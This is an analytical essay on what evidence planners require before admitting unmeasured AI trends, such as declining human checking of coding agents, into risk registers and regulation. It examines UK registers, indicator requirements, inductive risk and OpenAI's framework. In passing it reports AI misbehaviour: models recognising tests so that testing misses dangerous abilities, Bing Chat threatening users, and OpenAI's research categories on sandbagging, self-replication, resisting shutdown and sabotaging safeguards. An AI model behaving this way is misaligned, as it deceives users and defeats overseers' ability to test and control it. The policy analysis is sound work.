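# Evidentiary Standards for Admitting Unmeasured AI Trends into Policy Planning

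## What it means for a trend to count in planning

Governments and large companies prepare for things that have not happened yet by stockpiling medicines, training emergency teams, paying for research and writing rules. They cannot prepare for everything, so planners have to decide which trends deserve the effort. A trend here is a change that unfolds over months or years, such as an ageing population, a warming climate or a growing habit of leaving decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). An *admission standard* is the evidence that planners ask for before they take a trend into account.

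Planners often ask for a number, which is reasonable for rainfall or hospital beds but harder to supply for some of the hazards that researchers associate with AI, such as a gradual loss of human oversight or a shift in what people regard as normal. Planners who admit only what someone has counted may leave out these hazards however serious they are, but if they admit whatever sounds alarming, they will spend public money on problems that never occur.

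### From a first observation to a budget

The British government has published enough of its procedure for outsiders to see how it handles a trend. To notice trends in the first place, the Government Office for Science tells civil servants in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) to practise *horizon scanning*, an organised search for threats, opportunities and emerging issues beyond the current parliamentary term. Scanners look for "weak signals", observations that resemble background noise until somebody connects them with others. Defra's *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) describes one such exercise, in which the environment department collected signals from outside its remit to inform its executives and programme managers.

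The next step is to assess each risk. For the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified document, a department or agency is responsible for each risk. Its officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for a deliberate attack. They convert that chance into a score from 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (over 25%). They also score the impact from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of damage ranging from deaths to environmental harm. Outside experts then challenge the result.

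A risk that survives assessment goes onto a list or into a scenario. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The Government Office for Science took the scenario route in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which gives five contrasting accounts of the world in 2030 that departments can test their policies against. The office gave none of them a likelihood, reasoning that uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away when analysts collect more data or calculate probabilities.

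Money and rules come last. NHS England's *Risk management* (June 2026) records that the health service uses the national register to guide its emergency-preparedness assessments. It adds that the board asked in March how those preparations matched the organisation's own registers, since one of them listed cyber risk but not pandemics. The UK government's progress report on national resilience (2026) points to a new Supply Chains Centre and a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which governs emergency response.

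The admission standard applies at the assessment step. A trend that fails there may never reach the people who write budgets, even if everyone who did the scanning knows about it. Admission standards can therefore help explain why a trend that someone noticed was left off the list, but not why a trend went unnoticed. Sometimes an event forces planners to admit a trend. The 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which the UK government says builds on lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, although dependence on shared software had been growing for years before the outage.

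### Degrees of admission

A trend admitted into planning can count in several ways. At a minimum, officials watch it, which means little more than that somebody will notice if it gets worse. They may also pay researchers to study it, or prepare for it with plans, exercises and stockpiles. Finally, they may treat it as grounds for regulation, which imposes costs on people outside government and usually requires the strongest evidence.

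The British government already gives different AI hazards different status in its planning. It monitors how AI affects the risks on the national register, for example by making cyberattacks faster. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, said that many experts take loss of control over advanced AI seriously and that the state-funded AI Security Institute is researching it. Another minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), had earlier been asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, he did not commit to including them. He cited a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, that does include such scenarios, and a list of "chronic" risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*,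 observe that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of it a legal requirement.

The UK government uses different standards for admitting acute and chronic risks. The national register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, and the government asks for a percentage probability for these. Chronic risks wear away at the economy, security or way of life over many years, and the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, acknowledges that traditional probabilistic assessment works less well for them. For its 26 chronic risks, the government asked for a reasoned account instead, relying on literature reviews, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk feeds another. Anyone who says that planners have "excluded" a hazard therefore has to specify from which list,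 and at which level.

### Two hazards and a running example

*Loss of oversight* is a decline in people's ability to see, understand, correct or stop what AI systems do. A *norm shift* is a change in what people regard as acceptable or normal, such as letting AI make a kind of decision that people used to make. Each can reinforce the other. When people stop checking AI systems, checking can come to seem odd, which can lead more people to stop.

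Both hazards develop slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden loss of control, in which one very capable system takes damaging actions, from gradual loss of control, which has no single culprit or defining event. Gradual loss of control comes from many systems becoming embedded in society at once, an idea developed further in the theory of gradual disempowerment.

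Suppose, as an example to use throughout, that people check a falling share of what AI agents do at work. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, such as writing a program or handling correspondence. The share can fall without anyone becoming careless. Imagine a team whose agents take 200 actions a week, of which the staff check 100. A year later the agents take 1,000 actions and the staff still check 100, so the share has dropped from 50% to 10%. Agent activity is growing in programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

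It is unclear whether the share of checked work is falling, and in open-source software it may be rising. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and found a steady decline in the proportion of projects that accept every agent-written pull request without review. Agents' changes still got less review than people's did. The running example is a suspicion with some evidence on each side, as trends usually are when a planner has to decide about them.

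If people are checking AI agents' actions less often, as suspected, a planner would have trouble measuring the decline. Most unchecked actions do no harm, so most of the change leaves no trace. When an agent does delete the wrong file, the incident log records the deletion, but the planner can only guess whether a person would have caught the mistake. The decline is also spread over thousands of teams, none of which decided to check less.

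When a norm changes, behavior that was once a lapse may no longer count as one. In August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced, the company stopped making approval of each action the default in its coding agent on most plans. A user who let every action through unread was skipping a step before the change but is now following the default, so there is no lapse to report. A register of discrete events has trouble recording this kind of hazard, even if its compilers are alert and well informed.

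### Indicators, proxies and two kinds of error

An *indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly by a fixed procedure to track a trend. For example, the research group METR tracks the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete on their own about half the time, where length is the time a human would need. According to figures the Government Office for Science cites, this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

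A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. METR's series indicates performance on software tasks. It becomes a proxy if a minister reads it as a measure of general AI capability. The Government Office for Science warns that the series does not directly capture messier work or show how fast people will adopt AI.

An *indicator requirement* is an admission standard under which a trend counts only if it has an indicator or a numerical estimate. A committee applies one if it returns every proposal that lacks a percentage. The estimate can rest on judgement instead of a count. For terrorist attacks on the national register, officials assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then express their judgement as a percentage. The requirement can therefore be looser than it sounds, because an expert can meet it by naming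 a figure.

Planners can make two kinds of error. *Wrongful exclusion* means leaving out a trend that proves to be serious. Covid-19 is a partial example. Pandemics were near the top of Britain's list of risks, but until 2023 officials based the planning scenario on an influenza-like illness because they believed a flu plan would largely work for other respiratory diseases. A *false alarm* means admitting a trend that proves not to be serious. This would happen if a department hired inspectors because it feared people would stop reviewing AI-written code, and review then recovered without the inspectors' help. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

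### Three senses of "unmeasured"

An *unmeasured trend* is a suspected change that has no accepted indicator at the time of planning. The term covers three different situations.

Some trends are unmeasured because nobody has collected the data yet. Criminals use AI to produce fake intimate images and material for scams and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues find that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Banks and police forces know how to count fraud, so this gap is largely due to a lack of funding and organisation.

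Other trends can be measured only by proxy. Oversight of AI-written code, for example, depends on whether a person understood a change and could have stopped it, which leaves no reliable record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that about 61% had no recorded review and 84% showed no visible human involvement in review. The paper adds that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures could overstate the neglect. They could also understate it, since someone may approve a change without reading it. The number of review rounds, another proxy, gives a different impression. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues on nearly 279,000 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than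 for human-written code. Reviewers may be looking at fewer changes but working harder on each.

The hardest case is when people disagree about what would count as a measure. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. One reading is that each approval was a human check, so dropping the prompts reduces oversight. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that approval at that rate suggests habit and that the automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. An earlier Anthropic study of the same product raises the same problem. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the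 agent more often when something looks wrong, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. Oversight is therefore falling if measured by approvals but rising slightly if measured by interruptions, and more data of either sort would not settle which one to count. The Government Office for Science had already noted in 2023 that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics of AI.

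An indicator requirement applies equally to these situations but affects them differently. It delays the use of the scam figures until somebody pays for a survey. It admits code review, measured by whichever proxy happened to be available. It may keep the dispute over approvals out of planning for as long as the dispute lasts.

### What "systematically excludes" would mean

A planning process systematically excludes hazards of one kind if it leaves them out more often than others, for reasons unrelated to how serious they are. In terms of probability, take any given level of seriousness *s*. Systematic exclusion of unmeasured hazards means that

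P(admitted | seriousness *s*, unmeasured) < P(admitted | seriousness *s*, measured).

A test for bias against unmeasured hazards should compare admission rates among serious hazards only. Suppose there are 20 hazards with indicators and 20 without, and 10 in each group are serious. If officials admit 9 of the serious measured hazards and 4 of the serious unmeasured ones, they are systematically excluding the unmeasured. Now suppose that only 2 of the 20 unmeasured hazards are serious, and officials admit only those 2. They have excluded 18 of the 20, which looks far worse, but they have shown no bias against serious hazards.

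A single missed hazard, however harmful, does not show that planning is biased against unmeasured trends. The flu-based pandemic scenario was a bad miss, but not evidence of this bias, because a coronavirus is no harder to count than influenza. Famous cases in which someone gave an early warning without numbers and turned out to be right are not enough either, because the comparison must also include similar warnings that came to nothing, which are easy to forget.

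Seriousness is also hard to establish. Planners have to judge it from evidence other than the indicator, or unmeasured hazards will look mild only because nobody has measured them. The historical record can provide that evidence for hazards that ended decades ago. For loss of oversight and norm shifts, the evidence is mostly expert judgement, and experts disagree.

Finally, the definition does not settle whether the exclusion is a mistake. An official who leaves a hazard out of a plan because the evidence is thin does so for a reason unrelated to how serious the hazard is. If thin evidence is more common among unmeasured hazards, this practice systematically excludes them. It might still be the right policy if the false alarms it prevents would have done more harm than the hazards it misses.

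## The arguments for and against requiring an indicator

Suppose a researcher tells a government department that people are checking a shrinking share of the work AI agents do, and asks it to plan for the consequences. An official replies that the department will consider the trend once someone has measured it. This official is applying an indicator requirement. There are good reasons to do so, though some of them support a weaker rule.

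### What a number lets officials do

Requiring an indicator makes a claim about a trend testable. If a researcher claims that staff check 50% of agents' actions this year and will check 25% next year, a survey could show that the claim is wrong. Nobody can refute a warning that oversight "may soon erode", because the erosion can always come later. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with the same vagueness in expert forecasts by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline.

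Officials also need numbers to compare hazards. A department that spends money on AI oversight cannot spend it on floods or fraud, and a common scale, such as expected deaths or annual cost, lets auditors and voters see how it chose. The scores from 1 to 5 on Britain's national register serve this purpose. Without a common scale, the money may go to the hazard with the most vivid story or the best-connected sponsor. Comparison also helps officials judge how much of a problem is new. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk that AI models add to what people already face from older tools such as search engines.

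The principle has support across party lines in the United States. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Biden administration told federal agencies in a 2021 memorandum to use the best available science and data. The Trump administration withdrew the memorandum four years later, but then ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. An indicator with a fixed procedure meets that description more easily than a story does.

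Supporters of the requirement also expect it to limit lobbying and hype, since a company seeking subsidies and a campaign group seeking a ban would both have to support their claims with evidence. The evidence for this is mixed. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. An agency that gave weight only to sourced claims would therefore have discounted businesses more than any other kind of organisation.

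That gives the idea some support, but the researchers counted citations without judging the quality of the evidence, and few citations lead to a usable indicator. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and government documents at more than twice the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the sourcing to their associations. They can also lobby in private. Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' thin sourcing conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they suspect those calls are a delaying tactic. Their data are consistent with that suspicion, but a count of citations cannot establish a motive.

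### When the number is a guess

An expert can satisfy a loose indicator requirement by naming a figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain why such a figure may add nothing. They examined estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction and asked how a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic.

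Past cases or a theory can justify an estimate. An insurer can work out a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but no set of similar events exists for extinction by AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with training and skill in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

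Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why planners can't rely on track records to choose between forecasters of rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the accurate one was 95% likely to have the better score, so someone could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without visibly damaging their record.

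The estimates have not converged since. In September 2026, a warning from Anthropic prompted a wave of public questions about such probabilities, Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford also reports on a forecasting project involving Tetlock, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would kill more people than that, so the two estimates cannot both be right.

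Planners can still do arithmetic with unmeasured probabilities. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains the reasoning behind a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1% is assumed. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the expected number would be about eight thousand, and the calculation doesn't help a planner tell which figure is right. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that in a cost-benefit analysis the size of the catastrophe will make almost any guess look decisive.

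Their argument therefore counts against a rule that admits a hazard just because somebody has attached a figure to it. They would rather have experts state their fears plainly than convert them into what they call "pseudo-precise numbers". They ask for justification because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, but they ask for less when the measures impose little burden. They also accept forecasts of more ordinary developments, such as AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

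Loss of oversight at work belongs with these ordinary developments because it happens in many workplaces at once, researchers can observe it, and better evidence would change people's minds. Most objections to extinction probabilities therefore do not apply to it. A planner who cites Narayanan and Kapoor as grounds for ignoring every hazard without a number stretches their argument a long way.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development. One reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is defensible, but it depends on how bad an unnecessary restriction would be compared with a missed hazard, which no forecast can settle.

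Even a properly measured indicator can track the wrong thing. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to whether customers would buy that power as mainframes or as laptops and games consoles. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a similar worry in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want early warning if AI starts to automate AI research. They observe that most existing tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. A planner who relied on the existing tests could satisfy an indicator requirement and still misjudge the trend.

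### Which hazards get measured

Critics of strict evidence requirements object that researchers do not choose at random which hazards to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists six biases in how people produce evidence about AI, and argues that policymakers who rely on the existing evidence will systematically neglect certain problems.

The most relevant bias here favours effects that are easy to measure. A developer can readily train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, and can count those that remain. The model may still associate different groups with different traits, which is much harder to count. An official who tracks the open statements will see progress whether or not the subtler prejudice declines. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of tests designed to measure whether AI systems are harmless.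 Many of those tests mostly reflected the systems' general capabilities. In both cases the easy measure can replace the hard one, so officials may not notice that anything is missing.

Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023, the assistant threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies have a legal reason to stay silent, since Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning businesses that a written record of a known danger can be used against them in court.

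Selective disclosure matters a good deal for loss of oversight, because the best records of which agent actions a person approved, changed or stopped are in the logs of AI developers and their customers. Under an indicator requirement, a company that declines to publish this data helps keep the hazard out of government plans. The requirement therefore rewards companies for not collecting the data, or at least for not publishing it.

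People also discount harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that these successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The example fits their case awkwardly, because engineers had already seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, and managers discounted this evidence even though some of it was numerical.

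The remaining biases on the list come from who does the research. AI researchers are mostly men from a few countries, and may overlook harms elsewhere, such as those connected with caste in India. They also tend to value performance. One analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found far more appeals to technical performance than to users' rights or ethics. Many researchers also work for AI companies or receive funding from them. Such biases can also run in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that this inflates estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Planners therefore have reason to distrust the existing evidence, but they can't tell from the field's composition which way to correct it.

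Casper and colleagues base their historical warning on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Members of Congress used similar language in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

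These precedents show less about unmeasured hazards than they may appear to, because both hazards had indicators. By 1965 researchers had compared death rates among smokers and non-smokers in large studies, and by 1990 they had measured carbon dioxide in the air for three decades. Opponents asked for better evidence each time some arrived. A fixed requirement that admitted any trend with one sound indicator would have let both hazards in. Opponents can also delay action by leaving the standard of proof vague, so that nobody can show they have met it. The two cases also leave out the alarms that later faded.

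### Producing evidence as well as using it

Bengio and colleagues write that the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, also said that if capabilities suddenly jumped, waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk at all. Waiting does not always improve the evidence either, because an indicator that worked last year can become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so developers may miss dangerous abilities in testing.

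The dilemma is less severe if governments can get evidence sooner. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that they do so by requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside researchers access to AI systems and collecting reports of harm. Besides observed harms, they count as evidence comparisons with historical cases, simulations, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look somewhat more reliable than it is, since physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has one for norm shifts. Still, the advocates of evidence-based AI policy are asking for much less than a numerical indicator.

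Casper and colleagues reach similar recommendations by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since regulators need those rules precisely because they know too little.

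One proposal sets out 15 goals for process rules, most of which concern what developers must write down. Developers would register their most advanced systems, describe what each is for, and document their computing resources, security measures and shutdown procedures. They would assess risks themselves, have independent assessors do the same, write plans to reduce the risks, monitor systems after release, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, give regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, and let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and require labels on AI-generated content.

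Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that all this would burden companies by saying that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others may fear that the resulting information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

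The goals would help only partly with loss of oversight, because none of them covers the share of agents' actions that a person checks. Regulators could request that figure in monitoring reports, but only if someone already suspected the trend. The checking also happens mainly at companies that use AI, while the rules would bind the companies that develop it.

The two groups still disagree about expensive rules. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wanted a high evidentiary standard for risks behind "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues quote the article and complain that its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. Governor Gavin Newsom also left it unclear when the evidence would be sufficient when he vetoed SB 1047. He said that California's approach must follow empirical evidence, but also that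 the state should not wait for a major catastrophe.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, proposed a way around this during the debate over the bill. Under an "if-then commitment", companies or governments decide in advance which finding will trigger which safeguard. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to protect it well enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arrive can then agree on what to do if it does, and nobody can quietly raise the standard later. The method works for abilities that someone can test, but for norm shifts, planners would first have to agree on what to measure. An if-then commitment would therefore be no more help with an unmeasured trend than an indicator requirement is.

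### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science call the possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without considering how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, even if the statistics are identical, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

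A simple formula expresses the idea. Let *M* be the cost of missing a serious trend and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the trend is serious, leaving it out costs *pM* on average and admitting it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Planners should admit the trend when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a serious trend would do as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act only if the trend is more likely than not to be serious. If missing it would do nine times as much harm, a 10% chance is enough. A fixed admission standard ignores these differences because it requires the same evidence for funding a survey as for banning a product.

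Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let politicians weigh the consequences. This division of labour is attractive, and many officials have something close to it in mind when they ask experts for a figure. Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already decided that the evidence for it is good enough.

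Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by looking at choices that researchers make before they report a result. In studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and had to decide whether borderline cases were tumours. The more of these cases they counted, the more dangerous dioxin looked. Anyone building an indicator of oversight must similarly decide whether a click on "approve" counts as a check, as in the dispute over Anthropic's approval figures. The finished figure does not show how they decided, so officials who insist on a number do not keep value judgements out of their planning.

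The argument from inductive risk can be abused. A campaigner who imagines a large enough catastrophe can make *M* so large that the slightest suspicion seems sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. Officials can resist it by asking how much the evidence changes *p*, and by counting all the harm false alarms do, including the loss of public trust. The argument also raises a democratic concern, because how harmful each error would be is partly a political question. A fixed indicator requirement keeps unelected officials from deciding that question case by case. This is probably the best reason for a fixed rule, although whoever set the rule has made the same political decision once for everybody.

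### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented to show how the argument depends on them. A planning office considers 100 trends, 70 with an indicator and 30 without. A fifth of each group is serious, so there are 14 serious measured trends and 6 serious unmeasured ones. When the office assesses measured trends, it admits 80% of the serious ones and wrongly admits 10% of the rest.

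If the office requires an indicator, it admits on average 11.2 of the 14 serious measured trends and misses 2.8. It also misses all 6 serious unmeasured trends, for a total of 8.8 misses. Unmeasured trends make up 30% of the list but 68% of the serious trends it misses. The office also admits 5.6 of the 56 harmless measured trends, a false alarm rate of 10%.

Now suppose the office drops the requirement and judges the 30 unmeasured trends on narrative evidence, such as case reports and causal accounts. This evidence is weaker, so the office admits only 60% of the serious trends and wrongly admits 30% of the others. That adds 3.6 serious trends (60% of 6) and 7.2 false alarms (30% of 24), or two false alarms for each serious trend. The change is therefore worthwhile if missing a serious trend does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

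| Assumptions about the 30 unmeasured trends | Extra hits | Extra false alarms | Admission pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% serious, 60% caught, 30% false alarms | 3.6 | 7.2 | 2 false alarms |
| Only 10% serious | 1.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 false alarms |
| Only 40% of serious trends caught | 2.4 | 7.2 | 3 false alarms |
| 50% false alarms | 3.6 | 12 | 3.3 false alarms |
| All three of these changes together | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11.3 false alarms |
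| 20% serious, 60% caught, 10% false alarms | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 false alarms |

If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the office should admit unmeasured trends under the original assumptions. Requiring an indicator becomes the better policy if fewer than one in seven of the unmeasured trends are serious, if narrative evidence identifies fewer than 40% of the serious ones, or if it leads to false alarms on more than 45% of the rest. All of these values are plausible. The choice therefore depends as much on how well people judge narrative evidence as on how much they fear a miss.

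The office could also admit all 30 unmeasured trends without looking at evidence. Compared with using narrative evidence, this would catch another 2.4 serious trends and raise another 16.8 false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between two and seven times as bad, the office does best by admitting unmeasured trends selectively. Officials rarely know the ratio exactly, but they may be able to say whether it is nearer to one or to ten, and methods such as break-even analysis can help them.

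So far the calculation assumes that the office can take on more work. The office admits about 17 trends with the requirement and nearly 28 without it. If it has staff for only 17, each unmeasured trend it admits displaces a measured one. Two-thirds of the admitted measured trends are serious, compared with one-third of those admitted on narrative evidence, so the office would lose on average unless missing an unmeasured hazard did more than twice as much harm as missing a measured one. The case for the requirement is therefore stronger for an office with a fixed staff than for one that can grow, or that can admit unmeasured trends with little work by only watching them.

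The example also assumes that trends are independent and equally harmful. Real hazards vary in severity, and a loss of oversight could make others worse by hiding them. Nobody knows what share of unmeasured AI trends is serious. An advocate of the requirement may suspect that many of them have no indicator because there is nothing to measure, which would lower the share. Casper and colleagues would expect some dangerous trends to lack indicators because companies hide the data, which would raise it.

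### The cost of waiting for an indicator

Requiring an indicator can do harm even if every serious trend eventually gets one. Suppose that human checking of AI agents halves every year and that an indicator takes two years to build. If staff check 50% of agents' actions when someone first reports the decline, they will check only 12.5% by the time the indicator is ready and officials can include the trend in their plans.

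They may have to wait longer. The first reading gives only the level of checking. A second reading a year later would show the direction, but by then only an eighth of the original checking would remain. New laws also take time, and Transformer considers a case in which legislation takes another 24 months after a warning threshold is crossed. If lawmakers started work at the first reading and took that long, the law would arrive four years after the alarm, when a sixteenth of the original checking would remain, or about 3% of agents' actions.

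If checking halves every *h* years, a delay of *t* years leaves (1/2)^(*t*/*h*) of it. If it halves only every four years, a two-year wait leaves 71% and the requirement does little damage. If checking is stable or rising, as it may be in open-source software, waiting does no harm and spares the office a false alarm. The case for early admission therefore depends on how fast checking is declining, which is hard to know without an indicator.

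It also depends on whether people can reverse the decline. A manager who learns that staff have stopped reading agents' work can tell them to start again, and the harm may end there. Reversal is harder if the people who knew how to check the work have left, or if the company has taken on more than anyone could review. Norm shifts are also harder to recognize when measurement starts late. If the first recorded value is 12.5%, officials who never saw the earlier 50% may think 12.5% is normal. Analysts could reconstruct the earlier values if companies had kept their logs, so a rule requiring companies to keep them is more useful if adopted early.

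Officials can shorten the delay by funding an indicator as soon as they have reason to suspect a trend. To do that, they must accept narrative evidence as grounds for funding the research, because no other evidence exists yet. A department that requires measurements before it funds any research will have to wait for somebody else to produce them.

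## What current AI rules and risk registers require before a hazard counts

Published criteria differ on whether a hazard must be quantified before it counts. OpenAI lists measurability as a condition. European Union and California laws define the risks they cover mostly in words, and the British government asks for a percentage for sudden emergencies but not for slow changes. A gradual loss of oversight would have trouble qualifying under any of these rules, though often for reasons that have little to do with measurement.

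### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out which abilities of its AI models the company should test for and guard against. It covers only severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets all five of the framework's criteria.

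| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | Would a gradual loss of oversight meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm | No |
| Severe | A plausible account of the threat ends in severe harm | Perhaps, if many small losses add up |
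| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Perhaps |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Only if people could not reverse it |

Three abilities meet OpenAI's criteria: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which it calls AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development.

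OpenAI put five other abilities into "Research Categories", because they could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources
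- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging the code meant to restrain the model
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

OpenAI promises to study how these abilities could cause harm, develop ways of measuring them, and publish summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and may recommend changes to the policy. OpenAI therefore accepts an explanation of how an ability could cause harm as a reason to fund measuring it.

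The nuclear category shows how a measurability criterion can lower the status of a hazard even when nobody doubts its severity. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so measurability was not the only consideration.

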